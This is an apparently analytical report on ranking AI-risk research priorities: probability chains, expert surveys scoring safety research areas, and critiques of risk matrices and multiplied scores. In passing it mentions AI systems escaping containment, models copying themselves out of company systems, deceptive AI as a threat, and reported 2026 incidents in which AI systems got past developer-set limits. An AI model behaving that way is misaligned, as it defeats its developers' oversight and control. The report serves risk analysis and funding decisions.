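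The workshop also exposed a difficulty with premise 3. Even if alignment is hard, some careful developers could succeed, and their systems might help defend against the others. The participants found that premises 4 and 5 therefore covered very different situations, some with such defenders and some without. The derivative of the risk with respect to premise 3 misses this because it holds the later premises fixed. If research lowers premise 3 from 40 to 36 per cent, the risk falls by 0.5 points. If the same research also lowers premise 4 from 65 to 60 per cent, the risk falls by almost 0.9 points.

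### A survey that gave 1.6 per cent

A health economist used a similar method in 2022 to argue that most people worried about AI were overestimating the risk. He surveyed 42 readers of online forums on the subject, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's steps, except that he assumed advanced AI would arrive and separated catastrophes caused by a system out of human control from those caused by people deliberately using AI to do harm.

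He then picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the simulated risks were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty were 50 per cent or higher. He summarised them with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small probabilities much more influence than the ordinary average does. It came to 1.6 per cent, compared with an ordinary average of 9.6 per cent.

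Readers raised two objections that affect importance as well as the total. One concerned the choice of average. If a risk is equally likely to be 1 or 49 per cent, the catastrophe will happen in about 25 of every 100 such cases, so a funder should plan for 25 per cent, whereas the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 per cent. The economist thought that either average was defensible and that the whole distribution mattered more than any summary of it. But the objection is right for funders who choose between programmes by expected harm, and they should not use the 1.6 per cent.

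The other objection was that mixing the respondents' answers discards any correlation between each person's answers. Suppose one person gives every step a probability of 10 per cent and another gives every step 99 per cent. Their totals are about one in a million and 94 per cent, for an average of 47 per cent. Drawing each step's answer at random from one of the two people lowers the average total to 2.6 per cent. The economist found only modest correlations in his survey, but when he kept each respondent's answers together, the average rose from 9.6 to 17.3 per cent. Missing answers may explain part of the difference. The rest is the covariance in the formula above, which suggests that some respondents were pessimistic about several steps at once.

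The survey also produced a rough ranking of the steps. The economist compared the simulations with a risk below 3 per cent to those with a risk above 35 per cent, and looked for the steps whose probabilities differed most. Among the steps that concern out-of-control systems, he concluded that the best one to study was whether people could contain a system that tried to take over. His experts and non-experts also disagreed most on this step. The experts gave such a system about a three in four chance of escaping containment, and the non-experts gave it roughly even odds. However, he says in his conclusions that the best question to study is whether alignment will turn out to be easy. The method shows which answers would best separate high estimates from low ones, so it measures how much people would learn about the risk from each answer, not how much control they have over the risk.

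He did explain how a funder might use the information. In a high-risk world, it could be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AI for safety. In a low-risk world, governments could treat AI more like natural pandemics, with modest precautions and a large response if something went wrong. The information could be valuable because these policies are so different.

But a spread of opinion can reflect disagreement about something people could change, not only about an unknown fact. One reader imagined that a quarter of experts think misalignment will almost certainly be avoided and the rest think avoiding it is nearly hopeless. They might disagree about how hard the technical problem is, which research could settle, or about how many careless developers will have access to the technology, which a funder could try to influence. Both cases would produce the same survey answers, and therefore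 the same shares of variance.

### A ranking of barriers

A preprint from June 2026 ranks its parameters explicitly. It models the loss of human control over advanced AI by 2070 with a "bowtie", a diagram with threats on the left, the feared event in the middle, consequences on the right and barriers in between. Each of six threats has a starting probability, which the researchers multiply by the chance that each of its barriers fails. For deceptive AI, for example, they start from 20 per cent and give three barriers failure rates of 60, 50 and 45 per cent, so this threat contributes 2.7 percentage points. They then add up the contributions and simulate the uncertainty, which gives a median risk of 12.8 per cent.

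The researchers moved groups of inputs from the low to the high ends of their ranges and ranked the groups by swing, the resulting change in risk. The starting probabilities of the six threats had the largest swing, from 8.2 to 17.9 per cent. Techniques for aligning AI systems came second, with a range from 11.5 to 14.1 per cent. International governance and shutdown mechanisms had smaller effects, and access controls had the smallest.

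This order depends a lot on the grouping. The first group contains all six threats, whereas access control is a single barrier. In a recalculation from the preprint's inputs, no threat varied alone has a swing of more than about 2.5 points, slightly less than the alignment techniques have together. The comparison also leaves out controls on computing power, which act against three of the six threats. With the preprint's own ranges, their swing would be about 3.0 points, more than that of alignment. Because the researchers gave every barrier a range exactly 20 points wide, the ranking doesn't show which barriers are more uncertain.

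The numbers deserve little confidence. The researchers acknowledge in their notes that they inferred many of the failure rates from sources that don't state them. Their 90 per cent interval, 11.3 to 14.4 per cent, is narrow mainly because they assumed that every input varies independently, which lets high and low values cancel. The risk would be about 4 per cent if every input were at the low end of its range, and about 30 per cent if every input were at the high end. Errors that affect many inputs at once, such as general optimism about safety measures, could therefore move the result far outside the interval.

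The preprint also scores the severity of six consequences from 1 to 10, multiplies each score by a probability, and adds up the products. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 "conditional on the top event", meaning once people have lost control, and treats this as a sign that safeguards would contain most of the harm. But the calculation includes the 12.8 per cent chance of losing control, so the result is not conditional on that loss. Without that factor, the same inputs give a severity of about 14 on a scale that ends at 10. The researchers added scores for consequences that can occur together, so the sum has no meaning on the original scale.

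### When the structure changes

All these measures take the model's structure as given. The health economist tested one structural assumption in a later essay, using answers from the same survey. Carlsmith's chain includes no dates except the 2070 deadline, so it can't represent a catastrophe being averted because someone solved the alignment problem first. The economist turned the chain into a race between an AI catastrophe, a solution to alignment, and unrelated disasters such as nuclear war. He kept the probability of each step at its average and drew only the dates at random. Letting the dates vary reduced the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent.

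Part of that reduction is not reassuring, because in some simulations another disaster came first. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all danger at once, which the economist recognised as a weakness. Still, the race contains important parameters that the chain lacks. Moving the arrival of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because people had longer to find a solution. Nobody could have used the chain to measure the importance of a delay, or of faster alignment research, because both affect the calculation only through somebody's guess at one of the six probabilities.

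Donella Meadows, whose "leverage points" appeared earlier, would have expected something like this. Her list of twelve places to intervene in a system puts numerical parameters, such as taxes and standards, last, below such things as the lengths of delays, feedback loops, and the system's rules and goals. She thought people give nearly all their attention to parameters, although changing them rarely changes how a system behaves. If she was right, a ranking of parameters compares only the weakest ways to intervene.

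The economist's result supports Meadows only in part. It lowered the estimate from 9.8 to 6.7 per cent, a fall of about a third, and lowering one of Carlsmith's 40 per cent premises to 27 would have the same proportional effect. Carlsmith's own revision roughly doubled his total. Disagreement about numbers can therefore matter as much in these models as this change of structure, or more. Meadows was also writing about changes to the world, whereas the economist added time to a model, which does not make anyone safer.

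Her argument is stronger as advice about what to put in a model. She thought slowing a system down was often easier than shortening the delays in people's response to it, and the race model can be used to compare the two. She also made an exception for parameters that push a system past a point where it starts to behave differently, and some inputs of an AI risk model could do this. But a rule, a delay or a feedback loop can become a parameter once a model represents it, so her ranking is partly about what modellers tend to leave out.

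Even regrouping the same premises can change how they rank. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggests a shorter chain for people who think that a misaligned system would have many routes to a takeover. It merges the first two of Carlsmith's premises into one about the arrival of the technology, keeps premise 3, and merges the last three into the chance of a takeover. With his figures, the three steps have probabilities of 52, 40 and about 25 per cent, and the total risk is still 5.1 per cent. But the takeover step now has the largest derivative, at 0.208 points of risk per point, against 0.128 for premise 3 and 0.099 for the arrival of the technology. Premise 3, which tied for first in the original chain, now ranks second because the premises on either side of it were merged.

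The Longterm Wiki looks for leverage without using probabilities. It maps which factors influence which others in an interaction network, and identifies epistemic health as the point of highest leverage because so many factors depend on it. Yet in the site's own table, Epistemics scores below Technical AI Safety on both changeability and impact on existential risk. The two results needn't contradict each other. A factor that influences many others may influence each of them only weakly, and its effect weakens further if it has to pass through several steps before it reaches the risk.

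A count of influences also depends on how finely the author divides the diagram. If the network split public oversight of AI into three factors, as the table does, anything that affects oversight would have three influences counted instead of one. Counting can suggest a factor that a risk model has overlooked, but judging importance from the count would require estimating how strong each influence is and whether some work in opposite directions.

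## Expert surveys that score importance and tractability

A risk model can show how strongly its result responds to each input, but not how far ten million dollars would move that input. Funders usually have to ask experts about that. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked researchers to rate areas of technical work on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. It ranked the areas by the product of their two average ratings.

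They scored research areas rather than the parameters of a risk model, but the method is the same. Scoring areas has an advantage, because a funder can pay for research on monitoring AI agents but can't directly lower a probability.

### The questions and the answers

The researchers compiled a list of 105 areas from recent literature and conversations with about 15 experts, leaving out governance and policy. They invited 515 people, many of whom had written papers that exemplify the work in each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. Each respondent chose one or more of 20 categories that matched their expertise and rated areas within them. This produced 546 assessments, or about five per area.

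The importance statement was that resolving a sub-area's core challenges and implementing the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, defined as "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact". The tractability statement was that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements in addressing ...". The amount and period were the same for every area.

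Respondents chose one of five answers, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", or said they didn't know. The researchers coded the five answers from 1 to 5. They multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability to get its "promise", which can't exceed 25.

These statements are more definite than the Longterm Wiki's ratings, which aren't tied to a sum of money. Neglectedness needs no separate score because the ten million dollars is added to current spending. The statements also combine much as scale and solvability do in the 80,000 Hours formula, so if the answers were quantities, multiplying them would give leverage.

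| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
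| Evaluations of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas concern evaluations of dangerous capabilities, by the researchers' count. General theory about how neural networks learn received the lowest scores.

Respondents considered another group of areas very important but hard to advance with ten million dollars. Access control, which restricts who and what can reach a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. Only two areas scored higher on importance. Securing the hardware and software supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00, and preventing a model from copying itself out of a company's systems scored 4.00 and 2.75. Most of this group is security engineering, though it also includes attempts to find out what a model knows but doesn't reveal.

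O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years in these areas, despite their low tractability scores, and suggest that governments pay for some of them. This seems sensible, since fifty million dollars might finish a job that ten million could barely start. But the respondents didn't rate any larger sum, so the researchers are inferring that more money would work.

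Another 29 areas are unranked because fewer than three people rated them for importance or for tractability. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. They also include ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and evaluations of how well AI can automate AI research. A funder who works down the ranking will never reach these areas, although nobody has shown that they are unimportant.

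The published list of the fifteen most promising areas doesn't follow the researchers' stated rule of keeping only areas that average at least 4 on both importance and tractability. Safety in interactions between several AI agents, in eleventh place, has a tractability of 3.86. Understanding how language models reason, in twelfth, has 3.5 and also appears in the table of important but less tractable areas. Exactly fifteen areas do meet the rule, including the ones ranked 16th and 19th, so the researchers probably printed the areas with the fifteen highest products of the two scores instead of the fifteen that passed.

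### What agreement measures

A respondent who strongly agrees that an effect would be "significant" is expressing confidence that it would exceed some threshold. The answer doesn't give the size of the effect, and respondents may have different thresholds in mind.

Suppose a rater counts any reduction in risk of more than 5 per cent as significant. The rater is certain that solving one problem would reduce the risk by 10 per cent, and believes that solving another has a 50 per cent chance of halving the risk and would otherwise not reduce it. The rater could honestly choose "Strongly Agree" (5) for the first and "Neutral" (3) for the second, although the second has an expected reduction of 25 per cent. Ratings of this kind favour reliable work over uncertain work with larger expected benefits.

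Like the Longterm Wiki's changeability score, this scale can't record harm. One respondent worried that research on forecasting new capabilities, the first-ranked area, might also help people develop dangerous ones.

The word "measurable" may have helped evaluations reach the top of the ranking. An evaluation team can show after two years that it has built and validated a test, while a theorist may have little to show even if the work is going well. A test also doesn't reduce risk unless somebody acts on the result. The importance statement assumes people will implement the solutions, so the scores leave out the chance that a company sees an alarming result and releases the system anyway.

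Respondents also rated their own fields. Asking specialists is a reasonable way to get informed answers, but people tend to choose a field because they think it matters. Each field's score therefore comes from a different group rating its own subject, and a field with more generous specialists will rank higher. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check for this because the survey was anonymous.

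They take it as a sign of broad optimism that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. Most researchers would probably say the same about some part of their own field, so this is weak evidence that funders have many good opportunities.

### Rankings that depend on one answer

Only three people rated the importance of the first-ranked area, and all of them gave it a 5. It would have come third if one of them had given it a 4, and sixth if one had given it a 3. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations would have come first if the one person who rated their importance at 4 had chosen 5. Access control is 44th of the 76 ranked areas, and would have been 26th if one person had rated its tractability two points higher.

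Four of the top five areas have only three or four ratings on each question, and so do the bottom four. All five areas with at least 14 ratings on both questions rank between 6th and 25th. This pattern would be likely even if all the areas were equally good, because small groups of raters produce extreme averages more often than large ones.

A standard error measures how far an average would typically move if the researchers drew another sample of the same size. Detecting capabilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured is the area with the most ratings, 16 on each question, and its raters mostly agreed. Moving its score up or down by one standard error would rank it anywhere from 5th to 10th. Data-centre security has seven ratings and much more disagreement, and the same calculation would rank it anywhere from 15th to 57th. The calculation treats the respondents as a random sample,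 which they weren't, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Disagreement can also make an average misleading. Twelve people rated the tractability of designing AI systems whose safety can be proved, and their mean score was 3.33. But the variance was 2.97, and the highest possible variance, from an equal split between 1 and 5, is about 4.4. Many of them must have thought that ten million dollars would achieve either a great deal or almost nothing, so few of them held the opinion that the average describes.

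Comparisons between groups of areas are safer. Four evaluation areas with at least 14 ratings each have promise scores between 15.45 and 18.59. The six areas of theoretical and provable safety, with 10 to 12 ratings each, score between 8.04 and 13.06. The people who rated the theoretical areas had chosen that category as their own expertise, so loyalty to their field should have raised the scores. However, the question's two-year timeframe put theory at a disadvantage because theoretical work tends to take longer.

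O'Brien and colleagues call their results "directional" and want readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many. They had hoped for more respondents, and they accept that the limits of ten million dollars and two years put long-term work at a disadvantage. They defend the exercise because funders have to choose anyway. Earlier overviews described the field without ranking its parts, and O'Brien and colleagues argue that without a comparison, money tends to go to the most visible laboratories and the most popular approaches.

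That is a good reason to collect opinions, and a funder can use the survey to find areas that deserve a closer look. But the survey can't justify funding the first area before the sixth, because the samples are small and coding the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would reorder some of the areas.

### Two lists instead of one

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, rank importance and cost-effectiveness separately. Most of them work for RAND, a policy research organisation, Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, or other organisations concerned with AI or security. They began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects, which grew to 68 at a workshop. There, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts later rated the effort each project would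 take, and the researchers searched public sources to count existing efforts of a suitable size. They combined the results as follows:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last factor is a form of neglectedness. If three groups already work on a project, a fourth group gets credit for a quarter of the project's value, on the assumption that all four contribute equally.

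Before averaging the importance ratings, the researchers replaced 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in their scoring guide. A rating of 1 therefore counts against a project, which no rating could do in the 2025 survey.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
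| Government intelligence on threats, shared with AI laboratories | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Rules and tools for limiting what AI agents may do | 46.00 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing, which protects models and data while in use | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for assessing and auditing the security of AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Standards for expert teams that attack AI systems to test them | 18.00 | 1.27 |
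| Public hub of security guidance and training materials | 8.75 | 2.29 |

Gekker and colleagues conclude that many of the most important priorities are also among the most costly and complex to carry out. Nine of the ten projects with the highest importance have a cost-effectiveness of 0.18 or less. The exception is security assessment, the only project in the top ten of both original rankings. It has the second-highest cost-effectiveness score but is missing from the published list of the ten most cost-effective priorities, as a note in the appendix acknowledges.

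A project can have a low cost-effectiveness score without being hard, because the formula also lowers the score when many groups already work on it. The score tables don't list effort separately, so a reader can't tell how much of confidential computing's 0.02 reflects difficulty and how much reflects the number of groups already working on it. The projects also differ greatly in size. A national deterrence strategy involves much of the American government, while another project on the list would standardise the field's vocabulary. Defining a project broadly makes it both more important and more difficult, which could produce some of the pattern the researchers found.

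The recoding strongly affects both lists. The published mean and standard deviation for the deterrence strategy fit only one set of ratings: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. Their ordinary average is 4.00. The same reconstruction gives averages of 4.33, 4.25 and 4.36 for the three projects ranked just below it, so the deterrence strategy comes first only because of the recoding. The published order is right if a 5 means ten times as much as a 4, but the raters chose from descriptions and may not have had that ratio in mind.

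The resource hub's first place for cost-effectiveness depends even more on the recoding. Its figures are consistent with twelve ratings, with one 5, one 4 and ten of 3 or lower. If the 5 had been a 4, the hub's importance score would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25, and its cost-effectiveness from 2.29 to about 0.33. It would then have ranked eleventh at best. The researchers warn that their panels were small and that the recoding may amplify extreme ratings.

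They also disclose that Irregular helped design the method and sells red-teaming and security assessment, services that the second and third most cost-effective projects could promote. Workshop participants, not the authors, supplied the importance ratings, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether the method favoured anyone's business. The 2025 survey has a similar problem, because people who know enough to judge a field often have a stake in it.

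### Feasibility without tractability

Some surveys ask experts how probable a development is, which sounds like tractability but is a different measure. For *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues consulted 29 European experts on AI policy in two rounds during 2024. In the first round, the experts rated several possible developments from 1 to 5 for desirability and for probability. One was that the European Union would set up citizen panels or similar ways for the public to take part in governing AI. The experts tended to see the more desirable policies, including greater citizen participation, as less probable and less feasible.

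Tractability depends on how much a grant would change a policy's probability of adoption. A policy with a 10 per cent chance might rise to 30 per cent with a good campaign, while one with a 90 per cent chance can gain at most ten percentage points. Multiplying desirability by probability would therefore favour policies that governments will probably adopt anyway. Ojanen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the gap between the two ratings rather than their product.

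A much larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), consulted 272 experts but didn't ask how tractable each risk is to reduce.

### How the scores age

O'Brien and colleagues expected their results to become outdated quickly. Even before they published, new models that reason at length before answering had raised problems their list didn't cover, and respondents had suggested 16 further research directions. The researchers hoped to replace the survey with one they could update continuously.

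Some of the 2025 respondents' judgements seem to recur in the 2026 agenda. The respondents gave confidential computing 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, and the later experts also considered it very important but gave it one of the lowest cost-effectiveness scores. Both groups made similar judgements about protecting model weights and preventing models from copying themselves to outside systems. This is some evidence that the scores aren't peculiar to one panel, though specialists in a small field read the same papers and could share the same mistakes.

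AI laboratories had several containment failures in the summer of 2026, in which AI systems got past limits their developers had set. Someone rating access control today might well consider it more important than the 2025 respondents did, but its average score was already 4.75 out of 5, so it could rise by only a quarter of a point.

The effect on tractability is harder to predict. A failure can reveal a weakness that is cheap to repair, or make a company willing to accept restrictions it had resisted, and either would help a small grant achieve more. But companies may start spending so much on containment that another ten million dollars makes little difference. The failures don't show that the score of 2.75 was wrong, because respondents were judging what a particular sum would achieve over two years, not whether access control would fail.

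The tractability of the race between AI laboratories could rise more suddenly. In September 2026, leaders of some of the laboratories called for slower development. That would give a rater reason to reconsider if they had thought the race almost impossible to change because no company would slow down alone. Public calls are much weaker than a binding agreement, and companies can abandon them when a competitor moves ahead. But if the leaders would accept a joint limit, a modest sum spent on working out how to verify it might achieve far more than it could have a year earlier. This opportunity might last only a few months, while a published score can remain unchanged for years.

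The two years covered by the 2025 tractability statement end in early 2027, when researchers could check what progress each area has made. They could test the ratings directly only in areas where about ten million additional dollars had been spent. A funder who makes such a grant could help by recording beforehand what would count as a significant advance.

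## What arithmetic does to scores

Suppose a rater scores research area A 80 for importance and 20 for tractability, and area B 45 for importance and 40 for tractability. Multiplying the two scores gives 1,600 for A and 1,800 for B, so B ranks first. If the rater adds 20 to every score, A has 100 and 40, and B has 65 and 60. The products are now 4,000 for A and 3,900 for B, so A ranks first.

On an interval scale, both sets of scores express the same opinion, because the differences are unchanged and the zero is arbitrary. A change of order that comes only from how a scale is coded is a rank reversal. To see the cause, write I for importance, T for tractability and c for the number added to every score:

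(I + c) × (T + c) = I × T + c × (I + T) + c²

The last term is the same for every item, so it can't affect the order. The middle term grows with c, so a larger shift makes the ranking depend more on the sum of the two scores and less on their product. A has the larger sum (100 against 85), so it overtakes B once c exceeds about 13.

Multiplying every score by the same positive number never changes the order of the products, so on a ratio scale the ranking doesn't depend on the choice of unit. If the numbers assigned to ratings are all positive, an item rated higher on both importance and tractability also has the higher product. Changing those numbers can therefore reverse the order of two items only when one is rated higher on importance and the other on tractability.

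Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists several ways to turn five levels, from "very low" to "very high", into numbers, including 1 to 5, 0 to 4, −2 to 2, and 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With codes from −2 to 2, an item rated very low on both factors scores −2 × −2 = 4, the same as an item rated very high on both. Choosing to start at 0 instead of 1 can also change a ranking, though the problem is less obvious.

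### Recoding the expert survey

Access control came 44th of the 76 areas that O'Brien and colleagues ranked in their 2025 survey, with average scores of 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Coding the answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 would have lowered those averages to 3.75 and 1.75 and moved access control to 48th.

Both codes assume that the steps between answers are equal amounts. Each step might instead multiply importance or tractability by the same factor, say three. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities, as in the 80,000 Hours framework. Krisper describes a similar car-safety standard, in which engineers add ranks for severity, exposure and controllability because the scales are roughly logarithmic. Adding the survey's averages puts access control in 36th place, tied with five other areas.

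Access control moves this much because it has the largest gap between importance and tractability of any ranked area. The top of the table moves much less. The first ten areas keep their order when the answers are scored from 0 to 4, and the first eight do too, apart from ties, when the scores are added. Forecasting new capabilities, which ranks first, is at least as high on both averages as every other area except evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, which has a slightly higher tractability. So no recoding that preserves the order of the averages could put a third area ahead of both.

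This stability shouldn't reassure a funder much, because one different respondent could still change the order at the top.

### Recoding the Longterm Wiki's table

The products and sums below are this report's own calculations from the Longterm Wiki's ratings for changeability and impact on existential risk. The wiki itself doesn't multiply its columns.

| Root factor | Product | Sum | Product after subtracting 20 from changeability |
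|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI Safety | 3,825 | 130 | 2,125 |
| Lab Safety Practices | 3,250 | 115 | 2,250 |
| Algorithms | 1,500 | 95 | 0 |
| Surprise Threat Exposure | 1,400 | 90 | 0 |
| Epistemics | 1,000 | 65 | 200 |

In the full table, Technical AI Safety ranks first and Biological Threat Exposure second, whether the scores are multiplied or added. Recursive AI Capabilities, which concerns AI that helps to improve AI, ranks sixth when the scores are multiplied and third when they are added. A funder with money for three programmes would therefore include it only if the scores were added.

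The last column of the table treats a changeability of 20 as the real zero. No root factor has a changeability below 20, and whoever made the ratings may have used 20 for things that hardly anyone can influence. Lab Safety Practices then overtakes Technical AI Safety, as it would with any zero above about 16. The site doesn't say what a changeability of zero would mean, so readers can't tell which order its ratings support.

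### Why the best factor looks only five times as good as the worst

The products in the Longterm Wiki's table run from 750 to 3,825, so the best factor looks about five times as good as the worst. In the survey, the highest product is 4.6 times the lowest when answers are coded from 1 to 5. Coding the same answers from 0 to 4 raises that ratio to almost ten.

Narrow ranges like these result partly from the scale. The Longterm Wiki's table uses multiples of five, so the largest ratio it could show between two non-zero ratings is 20, and its changeability ratings run only from 20 to 65. If one factor were a thousand times as changeable as another, a rater who gave the first 65 would have to give the second 0.065. Critics of scoring call it range compression when very different quantities get similar scores.

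Compression can change the ranking as well as the size of the differences if it is stronger in one column than in the other. Suppose parameter X scores 80 for importance and 30 for tractability, and parameter Y scores 40 and 50. Multiplying the scores puts X ahead, by 2,400 to 2,000. But if X is really twice as important as Y, and Y is really ten times as tractable as X, then Y has five times the leverage and should rank first.

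How much compression matters depends on how widely the true values vary. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, found that the frequencies of 12 infections in donated blood in Canada covered about six orders of magnitude. When they sorted the infections into risk categories, the largest calculated risk in the "low" category was a thousand times the smallest. Under Cotton-Barratt's argument about logarithmic returns, tractability per dollar could also vary by much more than a hundredfold.

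Importance may vary less. In Carlsmith's chain of six premises, lowering the probability of the most important premise by one percentage point removes only about 2.4 times as much risk as doing the same for the least important. Importance can't differ much in a chain whose steps are all fairly likely, and each of his premises has a probability of at least 40 per cent. Broad factors should also differ less than individual projects, because each factor contains both good and bad opportunities, whose effects partly average out.

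Scores can also be close together because the rater is uncertain. Suppose a rater knows that one of two areas is a hundred times as tractable as the other but has no idea which. Both have the same expected tractability, so the rater should score them equally. A fivefold range of scores could therefore reasonably summarize what a rater knows, even if the true range is a thousandfold. But nobody has shown that this explains the Longterm Wiki's ratings, and raters who avoid the ends of a scale would produce the same pattern.

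Compression is probably a more serious problem for tractability scores than for importance scores. If so, multiplying the two scores gives tractability too little influence and tends to favour subjects that matter a lot but are hard to change.

### Risk matrices and their critics

Safety engineers have argued for years about similar arithmetic in risk matrices, which are grids with categories of frequency or probability along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown by a colour from green to red. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, noted that national and international standards had helped spread these grids to fields from highway construction to terrorism, although little research had rigorously tested whether they improved decisions. He argued that they can clearly distinguish only a small fraction of pairs of hazards and sometimes give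 the smaller risk a higher rating.

One of his examples, which Krisper retells, uses an American military standard. One tank leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The small leak has negligible severity and gets a medium rating, while the large one gets a high rating. But the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large leak. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category, which has no upper limit, so they get the same frequency score even though the small leak happens far more often.

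Cox's best-known example shows how a matrix can be worse than random. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each counts as low below 0.5 and high above it. A hazard that is low on both is a low risk, and one that is high on only one is a medium risk. Now suppose every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, so more severe hazards are always rarer.

| | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
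|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hazard | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| Second hazard | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.09 | Medium |

The same thing happens with any other pairing of a medium-rated hazard with a low-rated one on this line, because the low-rated hazards all have risks between 0.125 and about 0.14 and the medium-rated ones all have risks below 0.125. Someone who followed the ratings would always deal with the smaller risk first and so would do worse than by tossing a coin, which would give the right answer half the time.

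The example depends on the negative correlation between frequency and severity. Vatanpour and colleagues expect such correlations to be common because people have already worked to make the most severe hazards rare. A ranking of research subjects could have the same problem if people have already solved the important and easy ones, leaving important ones that are hard. The survey's scores don't have this pattern. The 15 areas with an average importance of at least 4.4 have a mean tractability of 3.8, while the 16 areas with an importance of 3.3 or less have a mean of 3.1. A positive relationship like this is more favourable for scoring, unless respondents gave the subjects they liked high scores on both questions.

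Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's warning on the blood infections, whose frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The matrix still worked, in that no infection in a lower category had a larger calculated risk than one in a higher category. They produced Cox's error only by adding four invented infections based on a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated medium, although their calculated risks were smaller than that of a real infection rated low. They concluded that organisations shouldn't abandon matrices wholesale, but should use them to inform decisions rather than to make them.

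This is only one small set of hazards, and none of the real infections fell into the high or very high category. The matrix was also better defined than most scores, because nearly all its frequency categories covered a factor of ten. An infection had to be about ten times as common to move up one category, whereas with ordinary scores from 1 to 5, nobody knows how much more a 4 means than a 3.

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices* includes a matrix with stated ranges for both probability and severity. One probability category might cover accidents with a chance of between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year at one site, and one severity category might cover between 1 and 10 deaths, with injuries counted as fractions of a death. Hazards in the cell that combines them cause between 0.00001 and 0.001 expected deaths a year. That is still a hundredfold range, but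 users know how wide it is. Funders could define tractability categories in the same way. For example, one category could cover programmes that would lower a probability by 0.1 to 1 percentage point per ten million dollars.

Talbot (2023) replies in *What's wrong with risk matrices?* that many critics confuse a flawed method with a flawed tool, perhaps because they have used matrices badly themselves. He is right that an organisation can define its categories carefully and look at other evidence. But careful use doesn't remove the problem Cox identified with negative correlation, since Cox's 2 × 2 example has exact boundaries and no rater error.

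Vague definitions add to the problem. Krisper points out that the car-safety standard lets engineers rate exposure to a dangerous situation by either its frequency or its share of operating time, and that the two can give different ratings. In a borderline case, a lower rating can halve the effort needed to develop a product, so a company has a strong reason to choose whichever definition produces it. Researchers have a similar incentive when they describe their own subjects to a funder.

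### The risk priority number

Failure mode and effects analysis multiplies scores in almost the same way as an importance-times-tractability ranking. Engineers list the ways a product could fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency, and how hard it is to detect in advance. They multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN). *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method well documented and easy to apply, but "seriously flawed from a technical perspective".

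Risk priority numbers range from 1 to 1,000 but can take only 120 different values, according to *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011). As many as 24 of the 1,000 combinations of ratings share one value. The gaps between values are large near the top, where the three highest are 1,000, 900, and 810. Multiplying two scores from 1 to 5 creates the same problem on a smaller scale, since the 25 combinations give only 14 different products.

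Ties matter when they give the same score to things that nobody would treat as equal. Wheeler compared two faults, each affecting about one vehicle in three. One makes the vehicle dangerous without warning, though engineers have a moderately high chance of detecting it at the design stage. The other is a flaw in the finish that they can't detect at that stage. Both have a risk priority number of 360 out of a possible 1,000, which is higher than the number for 862 of the 1,000 combinations of ratings.

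Wheeler suggested reading the ratings as the digits of a code instead of multiplying them, with severity first, occurrence second and detection third. The code avoids arithmetic that the scale doesn't support, but it gives the first digit complete priority over the others. One reader asked whether a fault coded 811 deserves attention before one coded 799. Applied to the 2025 survey with importance as the first digit, the same method would move access control from 44th to 4th, because only its tractability score had lowered its rank. Its rank would then range from 4th to 48th, depending on the method used to combine the same two averages.

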